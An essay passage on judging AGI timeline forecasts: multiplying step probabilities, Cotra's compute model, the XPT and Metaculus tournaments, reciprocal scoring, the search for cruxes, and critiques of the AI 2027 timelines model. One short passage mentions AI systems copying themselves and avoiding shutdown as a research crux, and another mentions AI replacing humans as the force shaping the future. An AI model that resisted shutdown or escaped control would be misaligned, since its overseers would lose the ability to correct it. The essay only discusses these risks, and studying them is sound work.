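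None of those probabilities looks extreme. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 60% chance, which they call optimistic, that suitable algorithms will exist in time, and a 40% chance that AI will learn quickly enough. They give a 16% chance that running costs will be low enough to compete with human workers, and a 46% chance that chip production will expand as much as necessary. Those four multiply to 1.8%, and the other six average about 78%.

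Multiplying many moderate probabilities always gives a small one. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, ten at 80% give about 11%, and ten at 90% give about 35%. A reader who thinks each figure is a little too low might therefore end up with a probability 20 or 50 times as high, despite expecting to disagree only slightly with the conclusion.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4% is low partly because they use the contest's demanding definition, which is roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than it costs to employ people. They stress that this excludes very expensive superhuman AI and cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities, so someone could accept their estimate and still expect AI to change the world before 2043.

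### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and such probabilities are hard to estimate by intuition. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress is fast, and that each of ten steps has a 95% chance of happening if it is and a 25% chance if it isn't. Considered alone, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 0.6%. But the true chance that all ten happen is about 30%, because nearly all the steps happen when progress is fast.

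In this example, a forecaster who correctly conditioned each step on the success of the earlier ones would give the first step a 60% chance, the second 80%, the third 90% and the rest close to 95%, because each success is evidence that progress is fast. If her figures didn't rise like this, she would have forgotten to update on those successes.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they took this into account. They agree that AI progress, running costs and chip production are strongly correlated, and say that their 46% for chip production would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed that the earlier steps succeeded. This is a good answer to the claim that they multiplied independent probabilities, but it doesn't show whether they raised the figures enough. An outsider can check that by asking what probability they would have given each step alone, and what they would have learned from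 the earlier successes.

### Steps that may not be needed

The multiplication also fails as an upper bound if AI could arrive without one of the steps. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five bell-curve variables is above its mean by requiring each variable to be above its own mean. That gives one in 32, but the correct answer is one in two, because a high value on one variable can make up for a low value on another. In the same way, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips.

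He also disputed the 40% step. A computer that learned no more efficiently than a person, but ran ten times as fast, could gain 20 years of experience in two years. That might be enough to make it a good AI researcher, and thousands of copies could then work on whatever was still missing. If AI doesn't need this step, and the other figures stay the same, the product rises from 0.4% to 1%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that many tasks require slow and expensive practice in the real world. Companies have spent billions on self-driving cars, yet the cars have taken longer than teenagers to learn to drive, partly because simulations leave things out and people have to check the results. They add that if suitable algorithms appear only in 2038, there will be little time left for training. They accept that AI might automate AI research first and then learn the other tasks quickly, and say they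 are open to a higher figure for this step. They also asked critics to name the alternative routes missing from the paper.

They deny that 0.4% is overconfident, because they think it follows from being uncertain about each step. But the same uncertainty can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose there are ten routes to AGI, and each has a 60% chance of failing given that the previous ones have failed. The chance that all ten fail is 0.6%, so AGI is more than 99% likely. Uncertainty about each step makes AGI improbable only if every step is necessary, which the critic disputes.

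Unlike Karnofsky's ranges, an estimate this extreme could be badly discredited by one outcome. If AGI as the contest defined it exists by 2043, a forecast of 0.4% gets a logarithmic score of 5.5, where lower is better, and if it doesn't, the forecast scores almost zero. A forecast of 50% scores 0.7 either way. 2043 is 17 years away, so the result can't help anyone judge the estimate today.

### When to trust a bound

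A bound is more trustworthy if its author has varied all the main inputs together. To see why, we can return to the simplified version of Cotra's model and set the computation needed five orders of magnitude below or above the central figure.

| Annual growth | 7 orders of magnitude needed | 12 orders needed | 17 orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 2033 | 2042 | 2051 |
| 10.7 times | 2027 | 2032 | 2037 |

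Varying only the computation needed, at the slower growth rate, gives a range of 2033 to 2051. Varying only the growth rate gives 2032 to 2042. Varying both gives 2027 to 2051, which includes the early dates that many forecasters now defend.

The inputs tend to grow together, because when AI works better than expected, companies spend more on computers, hire more researchers and train their models for longer. The earliest date in the table is therefore not as unlikely as it would be if the inputs were unrelated. Alexander remarks that Cotra's smaller errors mostly added to her large one. The cost of the largest training runs seems to be an exception.

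It also matters whether the author has named the causes the model leaves out and argued which way each would move the result. Cotra did this better than most. Karnofsky quotes her warning that the model's probability of AI would be too high in the very short term, around 2025, because developers would also need data, safety testing and regulatory approval. By around 2075 the probability would be too low, because people would probably have found other methods. A bound on the date could therefore be too early for one period and too late for another.

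Readers can then argue about how large each omission is. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought a shortage of suitable training data could hold AI back far more than Cotra allowed. Another answered that a company spending $10 billion on computation could spend a tenth of that to hire 2,000 trained professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to produce more data. The first replied that professionals might not know how to produce data for the hardest tasks. They didn't settle the question, but a sceptic of the bound can see what evidence would help.

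Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model quantifies an effect the original left out, AI speeding up AI research. By Alexander's account, Davidson added a term for it and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Anyone who expects this feedback to be weak can add the ten years back.

An author can give reasons for calling an assumption conservative or optimistic and still be wrong, as Cotra was with her adjustment for algorithmic progress. Authors should therefore give the widest ranges to the inputs they have studied least. Cotra told readers that algorithmic progress was that input for her, but she used a single growth rate for it.

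Crox varied the main inputs together. His scenarios put full economic automation between 2026 and 2035, with the central one in 2027 or 2028. The aggressive scenario requires AI to do every task by the end of this year, which is now extremely unlikely. The conservative scenario assumes that growth in spending and algorithmic progress slow severely, but its date is still earlier than Ord's median. All three scenarios share Davidson's assumption that AI can do steadily more of the economy's work as effective compute grows. If that assumption fails, as Yudkowsky suspected it would for GPT, full automation could come long after 2035 even if every input stays within Crox's range.

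## Whether accuracy on short-term questions shows whose long-term estimate to trust

Checking the inputs to a model takes a lot of work, and two people who have done it may still disagree about how much computation AGI needs. Comparing forecasters' track records would be easier, since they are public and we can compare them without accepting anybody's theory of AI. Using them also satisfies Christensen's Independence principle, because we can count a forecaster's past successes without relying on our own reasoning about AGI.

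Track records have helped people find good forecasters in geopolitics. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, began a four-year experiment in predicting political and economic events. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers, which won easily and beat even professional intelligence analysts. Tetlock and Mellers put the most accurate 2% of the volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, into teams together. A 2015 study by Mellers and her colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

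Most disputes about AGI concern much longer periods, and there is little good evidence on the accuracy of forecasts that long. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that people on both sides mostly argue from anecdotes, because a proper experiment would take at least ten years. The best exception is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear proliferation and national border changes over the following 5, 10 and 25 years.

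The study measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to something that happened than to something that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives scores of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for other experts on 25-year forecasts of proliferation. The specialists' advantage grew as the forecasts got longer. Borders were harder to predict, and specialists had no advantage there.

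So some people can forecast some things decades ahead. But Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-changing topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they suspect that the questions were fairly easy, whereas AGI could arrive after a few years of very fast change. The measure also tests only whether forecasters gave higher probabilities to the things that happened than to the things that didn't. A forecaster who gave 2% to everything that happened and 1% to everything that didn't would get a perfect score, but anyone planning for AGI needs to know whether the chance is 2% or 60%.

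### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, designed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to find out whether accurate short-term forecasters hold particular views about long-term risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. From June to October 2022, they answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

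The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions and forecast again. Participants had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

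By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated AI and that superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
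| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

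The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress. We can't tell from this whether they understood AI better or were just more optimistic about technology, which helped them on the AI questions.

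Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about slow trends, which continued. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat the trend rule.

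Scores on short-term questions can mislead anyone who uses them to judge timelines. A forecaster who always expects little to change will look good every year until AGI arrives, but will be wrong about when it arrives, which is the question we care about.

The Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The views of the most accurate quarter of participants therefore give us no particular reason to side with either those who are worried about the risks by 2100 or those who aren't.

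### How much 38 questions can show

Even without complications, 38 questions aren't many. Suppose 38 independent events each have a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 70% every time, and another says 60%. The first forecaster will get the better total score only about 75% of the time. It would take around 240 questions to raise that to 95%.

The 38 questions also weren't independent. Several depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who was wrong about that was wrong several times for one reason. If the luck in every pair of questions has a correlation of r, then n questions give about as much information about average accuracy as

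n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, 38 questions are worth about 4.5 independent ones. All 172 would be worth only 4.9. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which here is 5. The real questions covered several unrelated subjects, so the tournament as a whole probably did better than this, but the AI questions alone may have done worse.

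The same issue applies to the table of AI results. The experts' probabilities for the four outcomes were between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the results would favour the experts' view of near-term AI progress by about 65 to 1. If all four had a single cause, the results would favour that view by only 2 to 1 at the low end and 4 to 1 at the high end. The lower range is closer to the truth, since the same improvements in language models raised all the scores.

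A noisy measure of accuracy can also hide a real link between forecasting skill and long-term views. Suppose true skill has a correlation of 0.4 with low estimates of AI risk, but scores on these questions have a correlation of only 0.3 with true skill. The correlation between scores and low risk estimates would then be about 0.12 (0.4 × 0.3), below the roughly 0.15 needed for statistical significance with 169 participants. So the tournament found no evidence that good forecasters take one side, but it couldn't rule out a moderate tendency.

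### What has happened to more recent forecasts

Forecasters had also underestimated AI's test scores in an earlier tournament. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, and 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the Metaculus forecasts had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. These errors cancelled out across all the questions, so someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that the forecasts had no bias.

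The forecasts beat chance only narrowly. Metaculus uses a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the possible answers scores zero. The average was 0.70 in this tournament, compared with 2.17 for all similar questions on the site. Forecasts about two years ahead were no worse than those less than a year ahead, which is mildly encouraging for longer forecasts, though two years is still a short time.

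The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel answers new questions every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the panel predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

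That looks like a five-year error, but it amounts to about three problems. One reader pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems. The median forecast of 14% corresponds to about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different ones between them. The problem set also changes over time, and GPT-5.2 got its score on the set for the third quarter of 2025. The question will resolve at 33% or more, but models may score lower on later sets.

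AI progress has also nearly overtaken a forecast from this spring. The panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. This horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that the best model completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. By 8 May, three days before the survey closed, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

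In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were the more sceptical group. Since they are not always more sceptical than experts, the 2022 result does not justify moving all their current dates earlier.

Not everyone has underestimated AI recently. At the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict that year's AI progress. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

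| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
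| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents predicted two of the five benchmarks almost exactly, overestimated one and underestimated two. They did much worse on revenue. They could also give 80% intervals, which contained the right answer 87% of the time for SWE-Bench Verified but only 58% of the time for revenue. A forecaster can be well calibrated about benchmark scores but not about AI's effects on the economy, and many definitions of transformative AI depend on those effects.

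### Why good forecasters may be worse at AI

AI systems now do very well in general forecasting competitions. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. But Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One failure he cites is a forecast from this summer that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, before the end of the year.

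Alexander reports two explanations for why forecasters underestimated AI progress. The first is that they made one large mistake. AI abilities tend to improve together, so people who underestimated progress between 2022 and 2026 would get many questions wrong, and there is no reason to expect them to keep doing so. The second is that their method doesn't suit AI. Good forecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it a little for the present case. In AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, such as that more computing power reliably produces better models, may have done better.

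Some evidence supports the second explanation. In the 2022 tournament, continuing the trend was at least as accurate as human judgement. Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because some failed to extrapolate from earlier results. But this only helps a judge who wants to know next year's scores. To turn a trend in scores into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to decide what score would amount to AGI, and nobody has been able to practise that.

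Epoch AI also compared the accuracy of people with early and late timelines. Those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions. Those with later dates averaged 0.059, which is slightly better. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, from about −6 to 2.

In this test, the most direct so far, short-term accuracy favoured neither early nor late timelines. About 90% of the respondents expected such machines by 2040, so most of the "late" group had dates in the 2030s, and the result isn't a test of very late timelines.

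People with very different timelines might also score the same because they make the same short-term predictions. Epoch AI mentions Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expected it to take decades. They could agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland could think that a system with those scores is close to automating research, while Erdil could think it still lacks most of what a researcher does. If their short-term predictions are the same, we can't use them to judge which of the two is right about AGI, however many come true.

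### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Some disagreements are hard to settle even when the forecasters make different predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example on AI as Normal Technology. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%. He therefore overstates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000.

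F is clearly better than G, but their scores are nearly the same. They give different answers only when the true probability is below 1%, which happens on one question in 100. On those questions, G's logarithmic score is worse by only about 0.0025 on average, because the events nearly always fail to happen, and a forecast of 1% is then penalized only slightly. Averaged over all questions, the difference is about 0.000025.

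Luck affects scores much more than G's disadvantage does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so its standard deviation is about 0.3, more than 10,000 times G's disadvantage. Averaging over N questions divides the effect of luck by the square root of N. Making that effect smaller than G's disadvantage therefore takes more than 10,000 squared questions, which is how they get their figure of about a hundred million. With the Brier score, which penalizes small errors near zero even less, they estimate a trillion.

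These numbers assume that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels, because they give identical answers on 99% of questions. About 100,000 questions would then give F a 95% chance of coming out ahead. Only about 1,000 of these would have true probabilities below 1%, so a tournament of only very unlikely events could be much shorter, though it would still need far more questions than anyone has resolved about AI.

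Under logarithmic scoring, underestimating a small probability is much riskier than overestimating it, because a forecast of 0% gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who is unsure of a small probability has a reason to report the higher end of the range. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her best forecast under this rule is the average, about 0.5%, which is 50 times the lower figure. But someone with her beliefs should give that probability anyway, so I don't think the scoring rule makes her exaggerate.

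For timelines, this problem mostly affects extreme probabilities. We can't use track records to decide between someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by the end of next year and someone who gives it one in 100,000. Disagreements of many percentage points are much easier to score. If the true chance of each event is 10%, a forecaster who says 10% has about a 95% chance of beating one who says 60% after four independent questions. But it is hard to find four independent questions that are similar enough to the arrival of AGI.

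### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The 2022 tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for its long-term questions. This method rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, so the organisers can pay them without waiting until 2100.

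The idea is that if everyone works hard on a question, their answers should move towards the truth, so the best way to predict the others' answers is to look for the truth. Researchers tested this on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's estimates assumes that more effort brings them closer to the right answer and that they have no easier way to predict each other. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI risk. There may be little evidence for extra effort to uncover, and anyone who joins a new tournament can look up the medians from the last one. If forecasters all expect each other to start from the published figure, they can all do well by staying near it, and their agreement would then be almost no evidence that the figure is right.

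The same would happen with AGI dates, because Metaculus publishes a median that every forecaster can see. Reciprocal scoring could also penalise someone who knows more than her peers. Suppose a researcher has seen unpublished results and gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance, but she expects the rest of her group to say 10%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the group's answer, she expects a penalty of 0.25 for saying 60% and none for saying 10%. She would score better by leaving her information out of her forecast, unless she could persuade the others first. Reciprocal scoring can encourage people to think hard about distant events, but a high score isn't evidence that someone is right when her peers are wrong.

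### Looking for questions that would settle the argument

We could ask people who disagree to choose the questions that matter to them, rather than scoring whatever questions happen to resolve. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were worried experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31.

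The two groups began with median estimates of 0.10% and 25% for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and ended at 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said they changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they stayed so far apart.

Participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100 as much as possible. For each candidate question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their estimate for 2100 would be after either answer. The Institute could then calculate how much each group should expect to learn from the answer, and how much it should reduce the disagreement between the groups.

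It is hard to find a question whose answer would bring people's views closer together. Suppose, for example, that a worried forecaster and a sceptic consider whether evaluators will find a certain dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe today | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that evaluators find the ability | 60% | 20% | – |
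| Chance of catastrophe if they find it | 26% | 3% | 23 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 11% | 0.5% | 10.5 points |

Both forecasters' numbers are consistent. If evaluators find the ability, the sceptic triples his estimate, but the gap widens because the worried forecaster's estimate rises by more points. If they don't find it, the gap shrinks by almost half. The expected gap after the result is 18 points by the worried forecaster's probabilities and 13 by the sceptic's.

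If the two had agreed on how likely the discovery was, the gap between their estimates would have stayed at 19 points on average, however much each expected to learn. Neither could expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, so they couldn't expect the average gap to change, as long as the worried forecaster's estimate stayed higher. A short-term question can be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree about its answer. The 2022 tournament has the same problem, because its participants agreed much more about near-term AI than about AI risk, as *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports.

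One of the best real cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. Forecasting tournaments usually include questions on these topics, so even a perfect record on them would have persuaded few people in either group.

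Participants may have missed better questions, and the Institute invited readers to suggest some. But it noted that if one short-term question could remove most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably have disagreed less to begin with.

### What explained the rest of the gap

The two groups' timelines looked almost the same on one definition. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

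The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their median estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Such outcomes included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when and how badly things might go wrong, and answers to short-term questions about AI's abilities provide little evidence about that.

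These differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and it was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

One commenter on the project thought this should count against the worried group. He said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument probably isn't good enough if it can't bring smart people with good forecasting records anywhere near your view. He also thought superforecasters had less reason to be biased, because they had little to lose by changing their minds.

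This is a reasonable use of track records, but it depends on how well the forecasters' skill carries over to AI. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had good general records too, but they gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Their doubts about a long argument are still some evidence against it. Those doubts would be stronger evidence if they had also done well on earlier questions about AI, especially those on which they and the worried experts disagreed.

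More of those questions will resolve in 2030. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

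## What checking the model behind an estimate can show

When forecasters publish the model behind their estimate, anyone can check it without waiting for the outcome, whatever their own timelines are. They can run the model, change its inputs and compare it with past data. In 2025 several people did this with the timelines model released alongside *AI 2027*. They found errors, and the *AI 2027* team accepted many of them, but the two sides still disagreed about how seriously to take the possibility of superhuman AI in 2027.

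### What the 2025 model forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI agent that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The definition covers programming experiments but not choosing them, so it sets a lower bar than the Superhuman AI Researcher in the team's later forecasts.

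The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends a trend that METR found. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long skilled people take to do them. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Lifland and Jurkovic used the stricter 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025, and asked when that horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder.

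| Input (median, with 80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Time for the horizon to double, at the start | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that doublings keep taking the same time | 45% | 50% |
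| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |
| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Same |

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real projects lasting about six months. He raised the figure to ten years to allow for the differences between real work and METR's tests. These are working times, so a year is 2,000 hours.

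Lifland and Jurkovic drew values at random from these ranges thousands of times and calculated an arrival date from each draw. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, which made the dates earlier. Both got a median of 2027. Their other method starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and adds time for harder problems, such as handling huge codebases and working without automatic feedback. Lifland trusted this method more, and it gave him a median of December 2028. After considering factors outside the models, Lifland put his own median at 2030, and Jurkovic put his at 2028.

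### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model, and other readers posted tests of their own. The most important objection was to the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. However many we add, the total never exceeds

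4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028. It does so whatever horizon AI starts from and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. The table gives the time to reach Lifland's ten work-years from three starting points, before any speedup from AI doing research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time |
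|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 8.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

On the accelerating curve, lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by only about eight months, even though an AI system with a 15-nanosecond horizon could do essentially nothing.

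One reader ran the whole model with the 15-nanosecond start. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland correctly replied that medians of 2027 and 2035 are very different, but the early dates that had made *AI 2027* famous hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start. With the original inputs, the 40–45% of simulated runs that used the accelerating curve also had a large influence on the median.

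The curve affects the estimate so much that it needs good support. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that METR's horizon had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–25, compared with every seven months over 2019–25, but they had few data points for the faster rate. They also thought that people find it easier to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. The physicist doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Another reader objected that the model already assumed AI was speeding up research. If that explained the recent acceleration in METR's data, the same data couldn't also support a second source of acceleration.

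In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland also argues that growth in the horizon must speed up at some point. An AI that beats the best people at tasks of every length would succeed at nearly all of them, so its horizon would be infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. This is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but not a reason to expect it in 2027 rather than 2053. Lifland said the method's two biggest limitations were the difficulty of setting the shape of the curve and the fact that people disagree wildly about what horizon full coding automation requires.

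The past data aren't enough to determine the curve's shape either. The physicist fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. One had the same form as the team's curve, and the other accelerated more gently. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second gave one of a few months.

### What the team accepted

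Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the physicist a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely didn't represent a typical run of the model. They had also argued for acceleration because the delay between training a system and releasing it was shrinking. They withdrew that argument after the physicist showed that a shrinking delay was evidence against acceleration. They also agreed that they should have explained that their "exponential" version was faster than exponential once AI started speeding up research.

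Lifland at first defended the results for very low starting horizons, then said they were probably wrong. If AI had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, he would have given the accelerating curve a much lower probability. His inputs therefore made sense together only for the actual starting point. That's a fair defence of his April 2025 forecast, but someone who enters a different horizon can't trust the answer without reconsidering the other inputs.

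Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't change their position on the main question. Revised versions of the model still gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland said the chance was above 10% even without the accelerating curve, for anyone who accepted the rest of the model. He and Kokotajlo argued that some important inputs can't be estimated from data, so a forecaster has to use judgement or leave them out. Leaving them out is also a judgement, because a model that ignores AI's effect on research effectively assumes that the effect is zero.

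They also called their model the "least bad" one available and asked critics to produce a better one. The physicist declined because he thought any model of his would be very shaky too. Even the best available model can be too weak to support a decision.

### Bad code, weak support or an unreasonable estimate

A critic of a model could be claiming that its code is wrong, that the model doesn't support the estimate, or that the estimate is unreasonable. Each claim needs different evidence.

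The code did contain an error in how it calculated AI's effect on the speed of research at each point on the way to a superhuman coder. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant the extra speed, 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end, to grow exponentially, which would make research 1.87 times as fast halfway through. The program instead applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06. They disclosed the error in December 2025 and said it had affected the model's median by about nine months.

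The physicist had noticed a symptom of the same bug six months earlier. When he ran the speedup formula backwards, it implied that AI had made research in 2022 slower than it would have been without AI. The intended formula can't produce that result, because the extra speed shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative.

Even a program without bugs can give a forecaster little reason to believe its result. Here the bug mattered less than the choice of curve, because correcting the nine-month error wouldn't show whether horizons accelerate, or how quickly. Anyone who had shortened their timelines because the model looked like an extrapolation of data had a good reason to return to their earlier estimate.

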